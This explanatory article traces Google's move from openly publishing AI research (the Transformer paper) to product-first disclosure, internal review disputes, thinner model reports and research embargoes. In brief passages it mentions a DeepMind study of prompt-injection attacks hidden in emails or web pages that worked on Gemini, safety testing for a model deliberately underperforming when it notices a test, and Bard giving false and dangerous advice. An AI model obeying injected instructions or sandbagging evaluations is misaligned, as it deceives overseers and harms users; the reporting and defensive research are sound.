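# Google's 2023 decision to delay publishing its AI research

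## Google's open publication of AI research and the Transformer paper

In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, reportedly told the research staff that Google would share their papers only after turning the work into products. For more than a decade before that, Google's AI researchers had published their findings openly, usually in a conference paper or preprint soon after they finished the work. The best-known paper published this way described the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. OpenAI, a much smaller company, later used that design to build ChatGPT, which it released three months before Dean's announcement.

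### Dean, Google Brain and the habit of publishing

Jeffrey Dean joined Google in mid-1999 and in 2011 co-founded Google Brain, a research team that worked on neural networks until it merged with Google's other AI laboratory, DeepMind, in April 2023. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually to improve the program's output. Dean's profile on Google's research site lists papers that described Google's in-house computing systems, such as MapReduce in 2004 and Bigtable in 2006. He writes about the systems that crawl, index and serve Google Search: "We did not publish research papers on most aspects of this." So Google was never fully open, since it published work on general tools but disclosed fairly little about the systems behind its main business.

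Brain was one of the more open parts of Google. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a researcher whom Google had laid off from Brain that January, describes a bottom-up culture in which the team often placed more papers at the top machine-learning conferences than entire universities. For some time Google also tied researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company, so they had a personal reason to publish, apart from any prestige and recruits the company hoped to gain. A former employee may remember Brain too fondly, but the published record fits the description. As late as April 2022, Google researchers posted a paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and reported the type and number of chips they had used to train it (6,144).

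Most AI results reach the public through preprints and conferences; journals play a smaller part than in other sciences. Researchers submit a paper to a conference, where other specialists review it over several months. They often also post it as a preprint, mostly on the server arXiv, where anyone can read it before the reviewers have decided. At Google, a paper had to pass an internal review first. Eight current and former employees told the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin that the standard review checked for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets.

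Many of Brain's papers dealt with language. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A network that does this well also picks up other skills. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, gives the examples of answering questions about a text, summarizing it, and working out which person a pronoun refers to. Earlier software needed separate training for each of these tasks and still often did them badly.

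### What the Transformer paper disclosed

In 2017 the best machine translation systems relied on recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Information linking two distant words therefore had to be carried through every step between them. These networks were also slow to train, because processing words in sequence left idle much of the capacity of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Jakob Uszkoreit and five colleagues proposed dropping recurrence altogether.

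The Transformer kept attention, a way for a network to weigh how much each word in a sentence matters to every other word, which other researchers had already added to recurrent networks. In *Transformer*, a Google blog post for a wider audience, Uszkoreit (2017) explained it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To determine what "bank" means, the network compares it with every other word and gives each one a score, which can be high for "river". The network then averages the representations of all the words (the lists of numbers that stand for them), weighted by these scores, and uses the result to compute a new representation of "bank" that carries the sense of a riverside. Attention connects "bank" to "river" in one step, whereas a recurrent network would have needed a step for each word between them.

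In the mathematics, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query of one word with the keys of all the words to get the scores, and uses the scores to mix the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The formula handles every word of the input in the same few matrix multiplications, which those chips do fast.

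An outside team could rebuild the model from the paper because the paper contains the settings as well as the idea. The researchers trained a base model and a big one:

| Setting | Base model | Big model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in each half of the network | 6 | 6 |
| Numbers in each word's representation | 512 | 1,024 |
| Attention calculations side by side in each layer ("heads") | 8 | 16 |
| Parameters | 65 million | 213 million |
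| Training steps | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Training time on eight Nvidia P100 chips | 12 hours | 3.5 days |

The big Transformer model scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test using BLEU, a measure that compares machine output with human translations. This was more than two points above the best earlier systems. For English to French, the paper's abstract gives a score of 41.8 and its results section gives 41.0, but both are higher than the scores of earlier single models.

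*Attention Is All You Need* also reports the variations that failed or made no difference, which may be worth as much to a competitor as the successes. With one attention head instead of eight, the base model's score fell by 0.9 points. Cutting the model from six layers to two lowered its score on the development data from 25.8 to 23.7. A different way of encoding word order changed almost nothing. A team starting from the paper could skip all of those experiments. A training run of 3.5 days on eight chips comes to 672 chip-hours, which a university group or a start-up could afford. Google also released the code, and Uszkoreit told readers in his post that they could train a Transformer of their own with "just a few commands".

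Google had benefited from open publication first, though. The Transformer team took attention for translation from a 2014 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, and the shortcut connections between layers from a paper by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft. OpenAI would later get the Transformer the same way, from Google's published paper.

### From the paper to ChatGPT

OpenAI had its first GPT model in 2018, about a year after the Transformer paper (the T stands for Transformer). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief researcher and a former Google employee, had suggested the design to his colleague Alec Radford. The original Transformer has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output word by word. The GPT models use only the decoder, while Google's BERT, also from 2018, uses only the encoder. Google began applying BERT to search in 2019.

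Modern Descartes estimates that others needed five to ten years to produce workable alternatives to Google systems like MapReduce. With the Transformer, the lag in know-how shrank to about a year, although the first GPT was not a rival product. By 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, roughly 800 times as many as the big Transformer of 2017. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and Google released its answer, Bard, in March 2023.

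Google's publication of the Transformer can explain why OpenAI was able to build on it, but not why Google, with a head start, did not release a chatbot first. "Attention Is All You Need" describes a translation system, and OpenAI spent five years on the further work needed to produce a chatbot. Google had the same paper and the people who wrote it. A Bloomberg opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) blames the company's size. Former employees said that several layers of management had to approve an idea, and the co-author Illia Polosukhin said that Google would not move on anything short of "a billion-dollar business". The column also cites an estimate that 7,133 people worked on AI at Google in 2023, against about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI. Some of the former employees had left to found start-ups, and Google did not comment, so the column gives only one side of the story.

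### The patent

Google kept some legal control over the design. It filed a provisional patent application on May 23, 2017, four days after the conference deadline and twenty days before the preprint appeared. A patent applicant has to describe the invention publicly, but the patent's owner can sue anyone who uses it without permission. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the patent Google received in July 2020, claims a decoder that applies attention to the words it has already produced. This nearly describes GPT, but the claim also requires the decoder to take in representations of an input sequence, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model with no encoder. Google sought separate protection for such models in an application by Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural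 networks*.

Google has filed no known lawsuit over these patents. A Texas technology company, not Google, sued Anthropic over patents on attention, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. Google's restraint is consistent with its pledge, repeated in its *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation*, not to sue users or developers of open-source software over certain patents unless they attack first. Google has probably never enforced the Transformer patent, but private licenses or quiet warnings would not appear in court records. It was still seeking patents in the same family in January 2024, when it filed the application for Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2024).

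### Controls on publication before 2023

By 2020 some Google researchers were finding limits to the company's openness. Timnit Gebru, who led Brain's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several others, most of them at Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarizes four risks from the draft: training large models uses a lot of energy; the training text is too vast to check for racist or sexist content; the money and effort might do more good in research on models that understand language; and fluent machine text makes it easy to deceive people. Google was by then using BERT, one of the models under discussion, in its search engine.

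Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Dean told staff in an email that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to AI News (2021), he also said that Gebru had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when internal review needs two weeks. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that otherwise she would leave at a later date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her. In Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she said she took it as a message to other employees not to speak up.

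Dean's first reason is hard to reconcile with the company's usual practice. The draft had 128 references, and the conference had its own referees to judge whether any were missing. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The complaint about the deadline is more ordinary, though others, including a former Google PR manager, doubted that too. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against the dismissal by December 15. Dean later apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to an email that NDTV described. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, and the paper came out at the conference that March.

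Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Dave and Dastin reported that Google had added a second layer of review, which employees dated to June 2020. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of "sensitive topics", including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, and bias in Google's own services. The reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this procedure. Mitchell, who still worked at Google then, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if the company blocked papers for reasons other than good peer review.

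The reporters found three papers that Google had asked authors to soften. For a paper on systems that recommend content, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had warned of disinformation and political polarization; the final version says that such systems can promote accurate information and diversity of content. For a paper on translation, a source said, company reviewers had the authors tone down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the authors removed a passage on the legal risks.

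Google allowed the paper to be published in all three cases. Its reviewers cut what might embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits, but they left the technical finding in the third paper intact, where any competitor could read it. Dean said at the time that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. The older trade-secret check was meant to keep useful methods from competitors, and the Transformer paper had presumably passed it in 2017.

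## What Jeff Dean told Google's researchers in February 2023

### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not turned it into a consumer product. LaMDA had made headlines that summer when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. In December, Google's management declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz of the New York Times compared to pulling the fire alarm.

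The worry was about search, because digital ads brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Chatbots also mixed fact with fiction, which could damage people's trust in Google for facts. According to a memo and an audio recording that Grant and Metz obtained, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. About two months before Dean spoke to researchers about their papers, Google was already reassigning teams in research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference expected in May. In the same period, according to the Washington Post, it tightened its review of papers on language models.

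On February 6, 2023, Pichai announced a test launch of Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. He wrote in the blog post, quoted by Fortune (2023), that it was an exciting time to work on the technology "as we translate deep research and breakthroughs into products". Dean gave the research staff a stricter version of that message the same month.

### The rule

Dean told the quarterly meeting of Google's research division that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, the Post reported in May 2023. From then on, he said, Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Previously, a Google team could publish a finding and leave others, inside or outside the company, to build on it, as happened with the Transformer paper.

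Other outlets described the rule slightly differently. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* says researchers may release a paper after Google "has taken the opportunity to incorporate the findings" into its products. Read literally, this would let Google release a paper after considering the findings and deciding not to use them. Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, a short item on a Swedish technology site, describes a stricter rule, under which the public sees the product before the scientific article.

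The two versions have much the same effect on a paper about a faster way of training language models, because Google would certainly want to use the method. Their effects differ for a theorem, a failed experiment or a study of bias in Google's own services. The rule delayed papers rather than banning them, but on the strict reading a paper with no use in a product would never be published.

Dean's reason is true of the Transformer, but it does not explain why Google was late with a chatbot. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an explanation Pichai gave in 2025. He said Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but in 2022 it "still had a lot of issues". If Pichai is right, withholding papers would not have fixed the problems delaying the chatbot that winter.

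### How much is known

Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the Post on condition of anonymity. The newspaper interviewed 11 current and former Google employees for the wider story, but this does not mean that 11 people witnessed what Dean said. FOX Business and Feber both relied on the Post, so they add no further witnesses.

This evidence is thinner than what reporters had for other episodes at Google. Grant and Metz had a memo and a recording for the code red, and Dave and Dastin could cite an internal webpage for the "sensitive topics" review of 2020. No text of the February 2023 rule is public. It is reasonable to believe that Dean announced a change that put products before papers, but his exact words are less certain. The available evidence also doesn't show whether the rule had exceptions, how long it was meant to last, or whether "product" meant only something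 on sale or also a tool that Google used internally.

It is also unclear whether the rule covered DeepMind. Dean led Google's research division, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was still a separate unit with its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Feber's item mentions Google and DeepMind together, as if the rule covered both, but an announcement at a meeting of Dean's division does not establish that.

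The Post also reported that Google had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, while FOX Business put the number of AI studies published through Google Research at "several hundred." Both figures are hard to reconcile with the count Dean gave in December 2020, when, according to Dave and Dastin, he mentioned 200 or more papers on responsible AI among more than 1,000 projects in a single year. Nearly 500 studies in a little over four years is fewer than 120 a year, well below Dean's number for responsible AI alone. A project is not always a paper, and Dean had reason at the time to choose a generous count. Still, the Post's figure probably covers only part of Google's output, perhaps one category on its research website, so it would be a poor baseline for measuring whether Google published less after February.

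Google kept writing publicly about its research after February. Google Research's *2023 blog posts* (2023) lists several new posts from the last week of May alone, the month the Post's story appeared, including one on models that reason about charts, one on a test of agility for four-legged robots and one on grouping large sets of data without exposing anyone's private information. These posts don't show that the rule was loose, because the researchers may have finished the work long before February, and some of it may already have been in use.

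Google's public comments that spring did not address whether papers had to wait for products, who could grant an exception, or what would happen to research that criticized a product. In April, Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel answered Bloomberg's questions about AI ethics at the company by saying that responsible AI remained a top priority and that Google was "continuing to invest" in the teams that apply its AI principles. FOX Business asked Google for comment for a story about the publication rule and printed no answer.

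### Reactions among the staff

The Post reported that some employees responded to Dean's announcement with upbeat emoji during the meeting, and that some hoped the change would help Google regain its lead. The emoji are weak evidence of what people thought, since few employees would object in front of the head of their division. The hope is easier to take seriously, because many of these researchers had watched a much smaller company become famous with a design their own colleagues had invented.

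Others feared that outsiders would publish the same results first. Credit in science usually goes to whoever publishes first, and researchers who have to wait for a product launch can do little to speed up the launch. The wait could also hurt their chances of promotion if Google still considered outside recognition. An engineer whose unpublished method is used in Search may get a bonus, but future employers can't read about the work.

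Some people also feared that Google would use the rule to suppress papers critical of its technology, which was plausible after the 2020 dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper. Reviewers at that time at least had to object to something in a draft, and authors could argue with them or change a sentence. Under a rule that ties papers to products, a manager could hold a paper back without objecting to anything in it. It is not known whether any manager did so in the months after the meeting.

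Google also kept its older "sensitive topics" review for research on delicate subjects such as biometrics or children, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in Insurance Journal. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business. If they were right, Google in the spring of 2023 required an ethics check before a researcher could publish a paper on face recognition, but often not before a team added AI to a consumer product.

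### El Mahdi El Mhamdi's resignation

El Mahdi El Mhamdi was a research scientist at Google and an assistant professor at the École Polytechnique, near Paris, according to Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*. He left Google in February 2023 and told Bloomberg that he resigned because the company refused to confront ethical problems with AI directly.

The conflict was about a paper he had co-authored in late 2022. He summarized it as showing that a foundational AI model cannot be large, robust and privacy-preserving all at once. Part of the argument about privacy is that a very accurate model seems to have to memorize rare examples from its training data, which often come from individual people. Another part of the paper's argument concerns sabotage by a few malicious users when a developer averages what many users contribute. If honest users differ a lot from one another, the developer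 can't reliably tell a saboteur from an honest person with unusual habits, so every method of averaging can go wrong.

The possible error grows with the size of the model. For a fraction $p$ of malicious users and a model with $d$ parameters, the worst-case squared error in the average is roughly $p^2 d$. With one malicious user in a thousand and a trillion parameters, this gives

$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^2 \times 10^{12} = 10^6.$$

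The result depends on how varied the data are. It rules out models that are both secure and arbitrarily accurate, but it doesn't show that no large model can be safe enough to use. Still, it was awkward for a company about to release a large model to the public.

Google questioned El Mhamdi's participation in the research under its name. Instead of going through the process of defending the work, he offered to drop his Google affiliation and appeared only as an academic. He and his co-authors complained in a footnote that Google's approval system had delayed the paper for a long time. He told Bloomberg that to stay at Google, "you have to serve the system and not contradict it".

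This is his account, and Google did not address it in the reply Bloomberg printed. The dispute began before Dean's announcement, so it is better evidence about the existing reviews than about the new rule. It shows that Google could already delay an unwelcome paper without requiring that a product be built first.

Other departures are even harder to connect with the rule. Samy Bengio, who had overseen Gebru's work, and several other researchers had left for competitors in the two years before it. In January 2023 Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs, and the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance. Many researchers who left around then did so for reasons largely unrelated to publishing, such as the chance to turn their ideas into products sooner at a start-up.

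### Faster launches

Google sped up its product launches while slowing the publication of its papers. The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said Google's leaders decided after the code red that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Google scores its products in several categories before a launch. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that child safety still required a score of 100%, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

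Employees who tested Bard before its release often criticized it harshly. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch. In March, members of Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready, and people familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled them. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals.

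The Post reported new measures to release products faster as part of the same shift as the publication rule. If Google holds papers until the related products launch, the delay depends on how quickly it launches them. A finding that went into Bard within weeks might hardly be late, but one that needed a new kind of product could be held for years, and by then a competitor might well have discovered it independently.

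Google also became more closed internally. Employees told Bloomberg that the teams building new AI features worked in isolation, which made it hard for others to see what the company was doing. In one way, though, Google had been more closed before the code red. One former employee said engineers then had trouble getting access to its most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models instead.

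### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

On April 20, 2023, about two months after the meeting, Google announced that it would merge Google Brain and DeepMind into a new unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger as a way to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", with research that would power the next generation of products. In a message on the unit's website, Hassabis wrote of working with "greater speed" and making decisions more simply (Google DeepMind, 2023).

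For DeepMind this was a large change. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) describe it as a laboratory that people inside the company associated with ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. In February, Google's parent company had already said it would stop listing DeepMind with its more speculative investments and start counting it among its corporate costs, because other parts of the business were using DeepMind's technology.

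Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai. His first big project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that he was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Another executive, James Manyika, took over the rest of Google Research, which covered fields such as algorithms, privacy, health and quantum computing. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google changed its AI leadership again in August 2026.

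When the Post published its story in May, Dean no longer managed the researchers he had spoken to in February. They worked in two organizations under different heads. Pichai did not mention publication in his note on the merger. The February rule may have still applied in both organizations, one of them or neither.

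## What Google published and withheld after the announcement

Google kept publishing research after February 2023, but it disclosed much less about the large language models behind its products. The documents it released with those models show this most clearly, because Google wrote one for each generation and they cover roughly the same topics.

### What Google disclosed about its models

The PaLM paper of April 2022 described the model almost completely. Besides the size and the chips, Google gave the number of layers (118), the amount of training text (780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the share of each source. Half the text came from social media conversations, 27% from web pages and 13% from books. The paper also reported that on about 20 occasions during training, the model's error suddenly jumped. Each time, the researchers went back to a copy of the model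 from about 100 steps before the jump, skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and found that the jump didn't happen again. Anyone training a model of that size could use this method, which would have taken a lot of computer time to work out independently.

In May 2023, three months after Dean's announcement, Google released PaLM 2 with a technical report. Google said the largest version was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but had taken more computing power to train, and that it was withholding the exact size and architecture. It listed the kinds of training data without the amounts. CNBC soon reported, citing internal documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as much as PaLM. Google did include one general result in the report. In tests on smaller models, it got the most out of a fixed amount of computing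 power by increasing the model's size and its training text at about the same rate. This revealed little, because DeepMind had published much the same finding a year earlier.

*Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud, Alayrac and colleagues, 2023), the first report on the Gemini models, followed in December. It gave sizes only for the two Nano models, which run on phones and have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For Ultra, the largest model, it listed both computing requirements and model statistics as "Not reported". Google trained Ultra on "a large fleet" of its own chips in several data centers, but the report doesn't give the number of chips.

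The same report gives a fair amount of detail about engineering. When a chip failed during earlier training runs, Google had to reload the model from storage. For Gemini, it kept spare copies in the memory of other machines, which helped raise the share of time spent on useful new training steps from 85% to 97%. Google also expected a faulty chip to disrupt training every week or two by returning a wrong number without warning, and described how it found such chips. Few companies trained models at a scale where this mattered, but OpenAI was one of them.

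| Model and date of document | Size | Training data | Computing power | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022 | 540 billion parameters | 780 billion tokens, with the share of each source | 6,144 chips, with training time | Full settings |
| PaLM 2, May 2023 | Withheld | Kinds of data only | "More" than PaLM | Transformer, details withheld |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Not reported | Kinds of data only | Type of chip, no number | Decoder-only Transformer, few settings |
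| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not given | Kinds of data only | Type of chip, no number | Mixture of experts, no settings |

The document for Gemini 3 Pro is a model card, a short standard description of a model, its uses and its limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* identifies the design as a sparse mixture of experts, a network that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and learns to send each token to only a few of them. This allows the whole model to be very large while keeping the computation for each token small. Google cites eight papers for this idea. Six are by researchers at Google or DeepMind, all from 2022 or earlier. The most recent of the eight, from 2024, is by the French start-up Mistral. The citations don't reveal everything Google used, but anyone who wants to understand the design of Gemini 3 Pro has to rely mostly on what Google published before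 the February 2023 rule. The entries on design and training data in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refer the reader back to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

Outside groups have graded Google on what it discloses about training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies item by item on their disclosures. Its *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives Google a point for telling people who open an account whether it trains on their data, but Google doesn't name the products that supply such data. The European Union now requires a public summary of training data, and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades these summaries. It gave Google a C for Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download. According to the lab's *gemma 4*, when asked to list its large public data sources, Google wrote that they covered "various sectors such as educational,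 government, legal, and research sectors". The lab found the summary nearly identical to the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

The February 2023 rule can't fully explain why Google withheld these details. PaLM 2 was already part of Bard when Google released its report on the model, so a full description would have complied with the rule as the Post reported it. Google was probably also responding to OpenAI, which had published a technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, hardware or training data.

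### Dean's account in 2025

In the podcast interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, released in February 2025, host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Google should have kept the Transformer to itself. Shazeer, one of its inventors, who had returned to Google in 2024 after a few years away, said he was glad it had spread, but added that "these days we do publish a little less". Dean then explained how Google chose what to publish.

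Dean said Google might never publish work it considers "super critical". It puts some other work into its products first, then decides whether to write a full paper or only a "lightweight discussion" that leaves out some of the details. It publishes the rest openly to help the field advance. Dean said Google still published many papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

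His example of publishing after release was photography on Google's Pixel phones. Night Sight, which takes usable pictures in very dim light, reached the phones in November 2018. The camera takes a rapid series of short exposures instead of a single long one. Software then aligns and averages them, removing much of the random speckle without blurring the picture when the user's hand shakes. Google explained the basic method in a blog post at launch and published a full research paper about a year later.

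The example shows that at least one Google team had released a product first and published the paper afterward more than four years before Dean's announcement. The announcement was new mainly because it extended this practice to AI research in general. The practice is easier to follow in phone photography, where a team knows which product its work is for and when it will launch, than in research on better ways to train neural networks, where researchers often know neither.

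Under the policy Dean described, Google could publish some work immediately, without a product, which the February 2023 rule as reported didn't allow. But a product launch no longer guaranteed a paper, because Google might still publish only an outline or nothing. The rule may have changed over those two years, or the people who described it to the Post may have left out exceptions. Patel didn't ask about the 2023 meeting, and Dean didn't say how much work fell into each group or who decided.

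### The six-month embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research by introducing tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. The report was based on accounts from seven current and former research scientists at the laboratory. Papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) now had to wait six months if the company considered them "strategic". Two people said that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

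If the six-month embargo also covers conference submissions, a team that finishes a paper in early May, just in time for the NeurIPS deadline, has to wait until November to submit it. By then, the team has also missed the autumn deadline for ICLR, another large conference. The next one, ICML, takes papers in January and meets in July. The team could post a preprint in November, but it would present the work 14 months after finishing it.

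The embargo ends after six months, so a team whose method never reaches a product could in principle publish it then if the reviewers approve. The review may therefore matter more to many researchers than the delay. One former employee told the newspaper that publishing on generative AI had become almost impossible.

Former researchers also said that DeepMind was reluctant to release results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. A current employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than other models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because releasing it might look like retaliation. If both stories are true, DeepMind was avoiding public comparisons with OpenAI whichever company came out worse, as well as protecting Gemini's reputation. Both stories come from one anonymous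 employee, and neither paper is public.

DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said the changes were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on papers that the company later rejected for competitive reasons. The same person said DeepMind published hundreds of papers a year and didn't block work on Gemini's security.

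A paper that Google DeepMind researchers published in May 2025 gives some support to that last point. It is about defending Gemini against hidden instructions, which an attacker can place in an email or web page for the model to read. It describes attacks that had worked on Gemini and defenses that failed once the attacker adapted. But a company can more easily approve a paper about fixing a weakness than one that ranks its product below a competitor's. DeepMind did not deny that it had an embargo.

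### The papers that still came out

Google DeepMind's announcements show no sharp drop in its number of conference papers, which suggests that the rule and the embargo did not stop most publication. The laboratory said it was presenting more than 80 papers at ICML in July 2023, more than 80 at ICML in July 2024, and more than 100 at NeurIPS in December 2024.

The two ICML figures are useful to compare because researchers had to submit papers for the 2023 conference in January of that year, before Dean's announcement, while the 2024 papers came a year after it. The conference grew from about 1,830 accepted papers to about 2,610. If DeepMind had close to 80 both times, its share fell from about 4.4% to 3.1%. But "more than 80" is vague, and many universities and companies entered the field in those years, so a smaller share is weak evidence of secrecy.

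A count also gives every paper the same weight. If Google had withheld only the Transformer paper in 2017, its total would have fallen by one. The better test is whether Google still published methods a competitor would want, and it published at least some.

In August 2024 Charlie Snell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted a paper on having a model do more computation while it answers a question. The model could generate several answers and have a second model pick the best, or revise its first answer step by step. With the right method for each question, a small model could beat one 14 times its size on problems it already had some chance of solving. The following month OpenAI released o1, which was built around a similar idea, and kept most of its method secret. On the last day of 2024, Google Research posted a paper on Titans, a design with a memory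 that keeps learning as the model processes text. The researchers tested it on texts of more than two million tokens and presented it as an improvement on Transformers.

Neither paper proves that Google released its best ideas promptly. Outsiders can see when a team posts a preprint but not when it finished the work, so Google could have held these papers for six months without their knowing. Snell's co-authors may also have found it easier to publish because Snell, as a student, needed publications. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Google has an equally important method that it never released.

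Google also published work in outline, as Dean had described. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in Nature on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. They did not release the code with the paper, and scientists could use the program only through a website with a daily limit. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. Google DeepMind released the code for academic use that November.

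### Late model cards

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its significant new models that included their limits and safety test results. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered this version experimental and would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available. It posted a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card contained little information about dangerous capabilities.

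Delaying this publication until after the product launch was more serious than delaying a paper on training methods, which competitors can wait for and the public loses little by getting late. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro with no account of its safety tests. It is hard to check whether such delays were common, because Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives the dates of the latest updates for its Gemma models, not of first publication. The cards for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 are both dated February 25, 2025, long after people could download those models.

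Google was quicker with Gemini 4 in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the company first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30. Google explained its safety measures 13 days later in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). That month it also published a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the model's possible use in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons, tests by outside groups, and whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately does worse.

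On October 28, Google introduced a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and described it as its strongest (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

The PaLM paper was useful mainly to people who wanted to build a similar model, while the Argon report is aimed at people who want to know whether the model is dangerous. Google may well have told the public more about its models' risks in 2026 than in 2022, while telling other researchers much less about how it made them.

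### Contracts that forbid criticism

On November 3, 2026, the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind employees in London had contracts that barred them from criticizing Google, even after they left. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post had seen one of the contracts and spoken to two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The dispute had grown after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, told the BBC she opposed Google's military work.

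The clause forbids criticism, even criticism based entirely on public information. Some headlines called it a nondisclosure agreement, but that term refers to a contract that protects secrets. The clause also isn't a rule about research papers. A scientist could get a paper on Gemini's faults through Google's review, leave the company, and then break the contract by complaining about the same faults in an interview.

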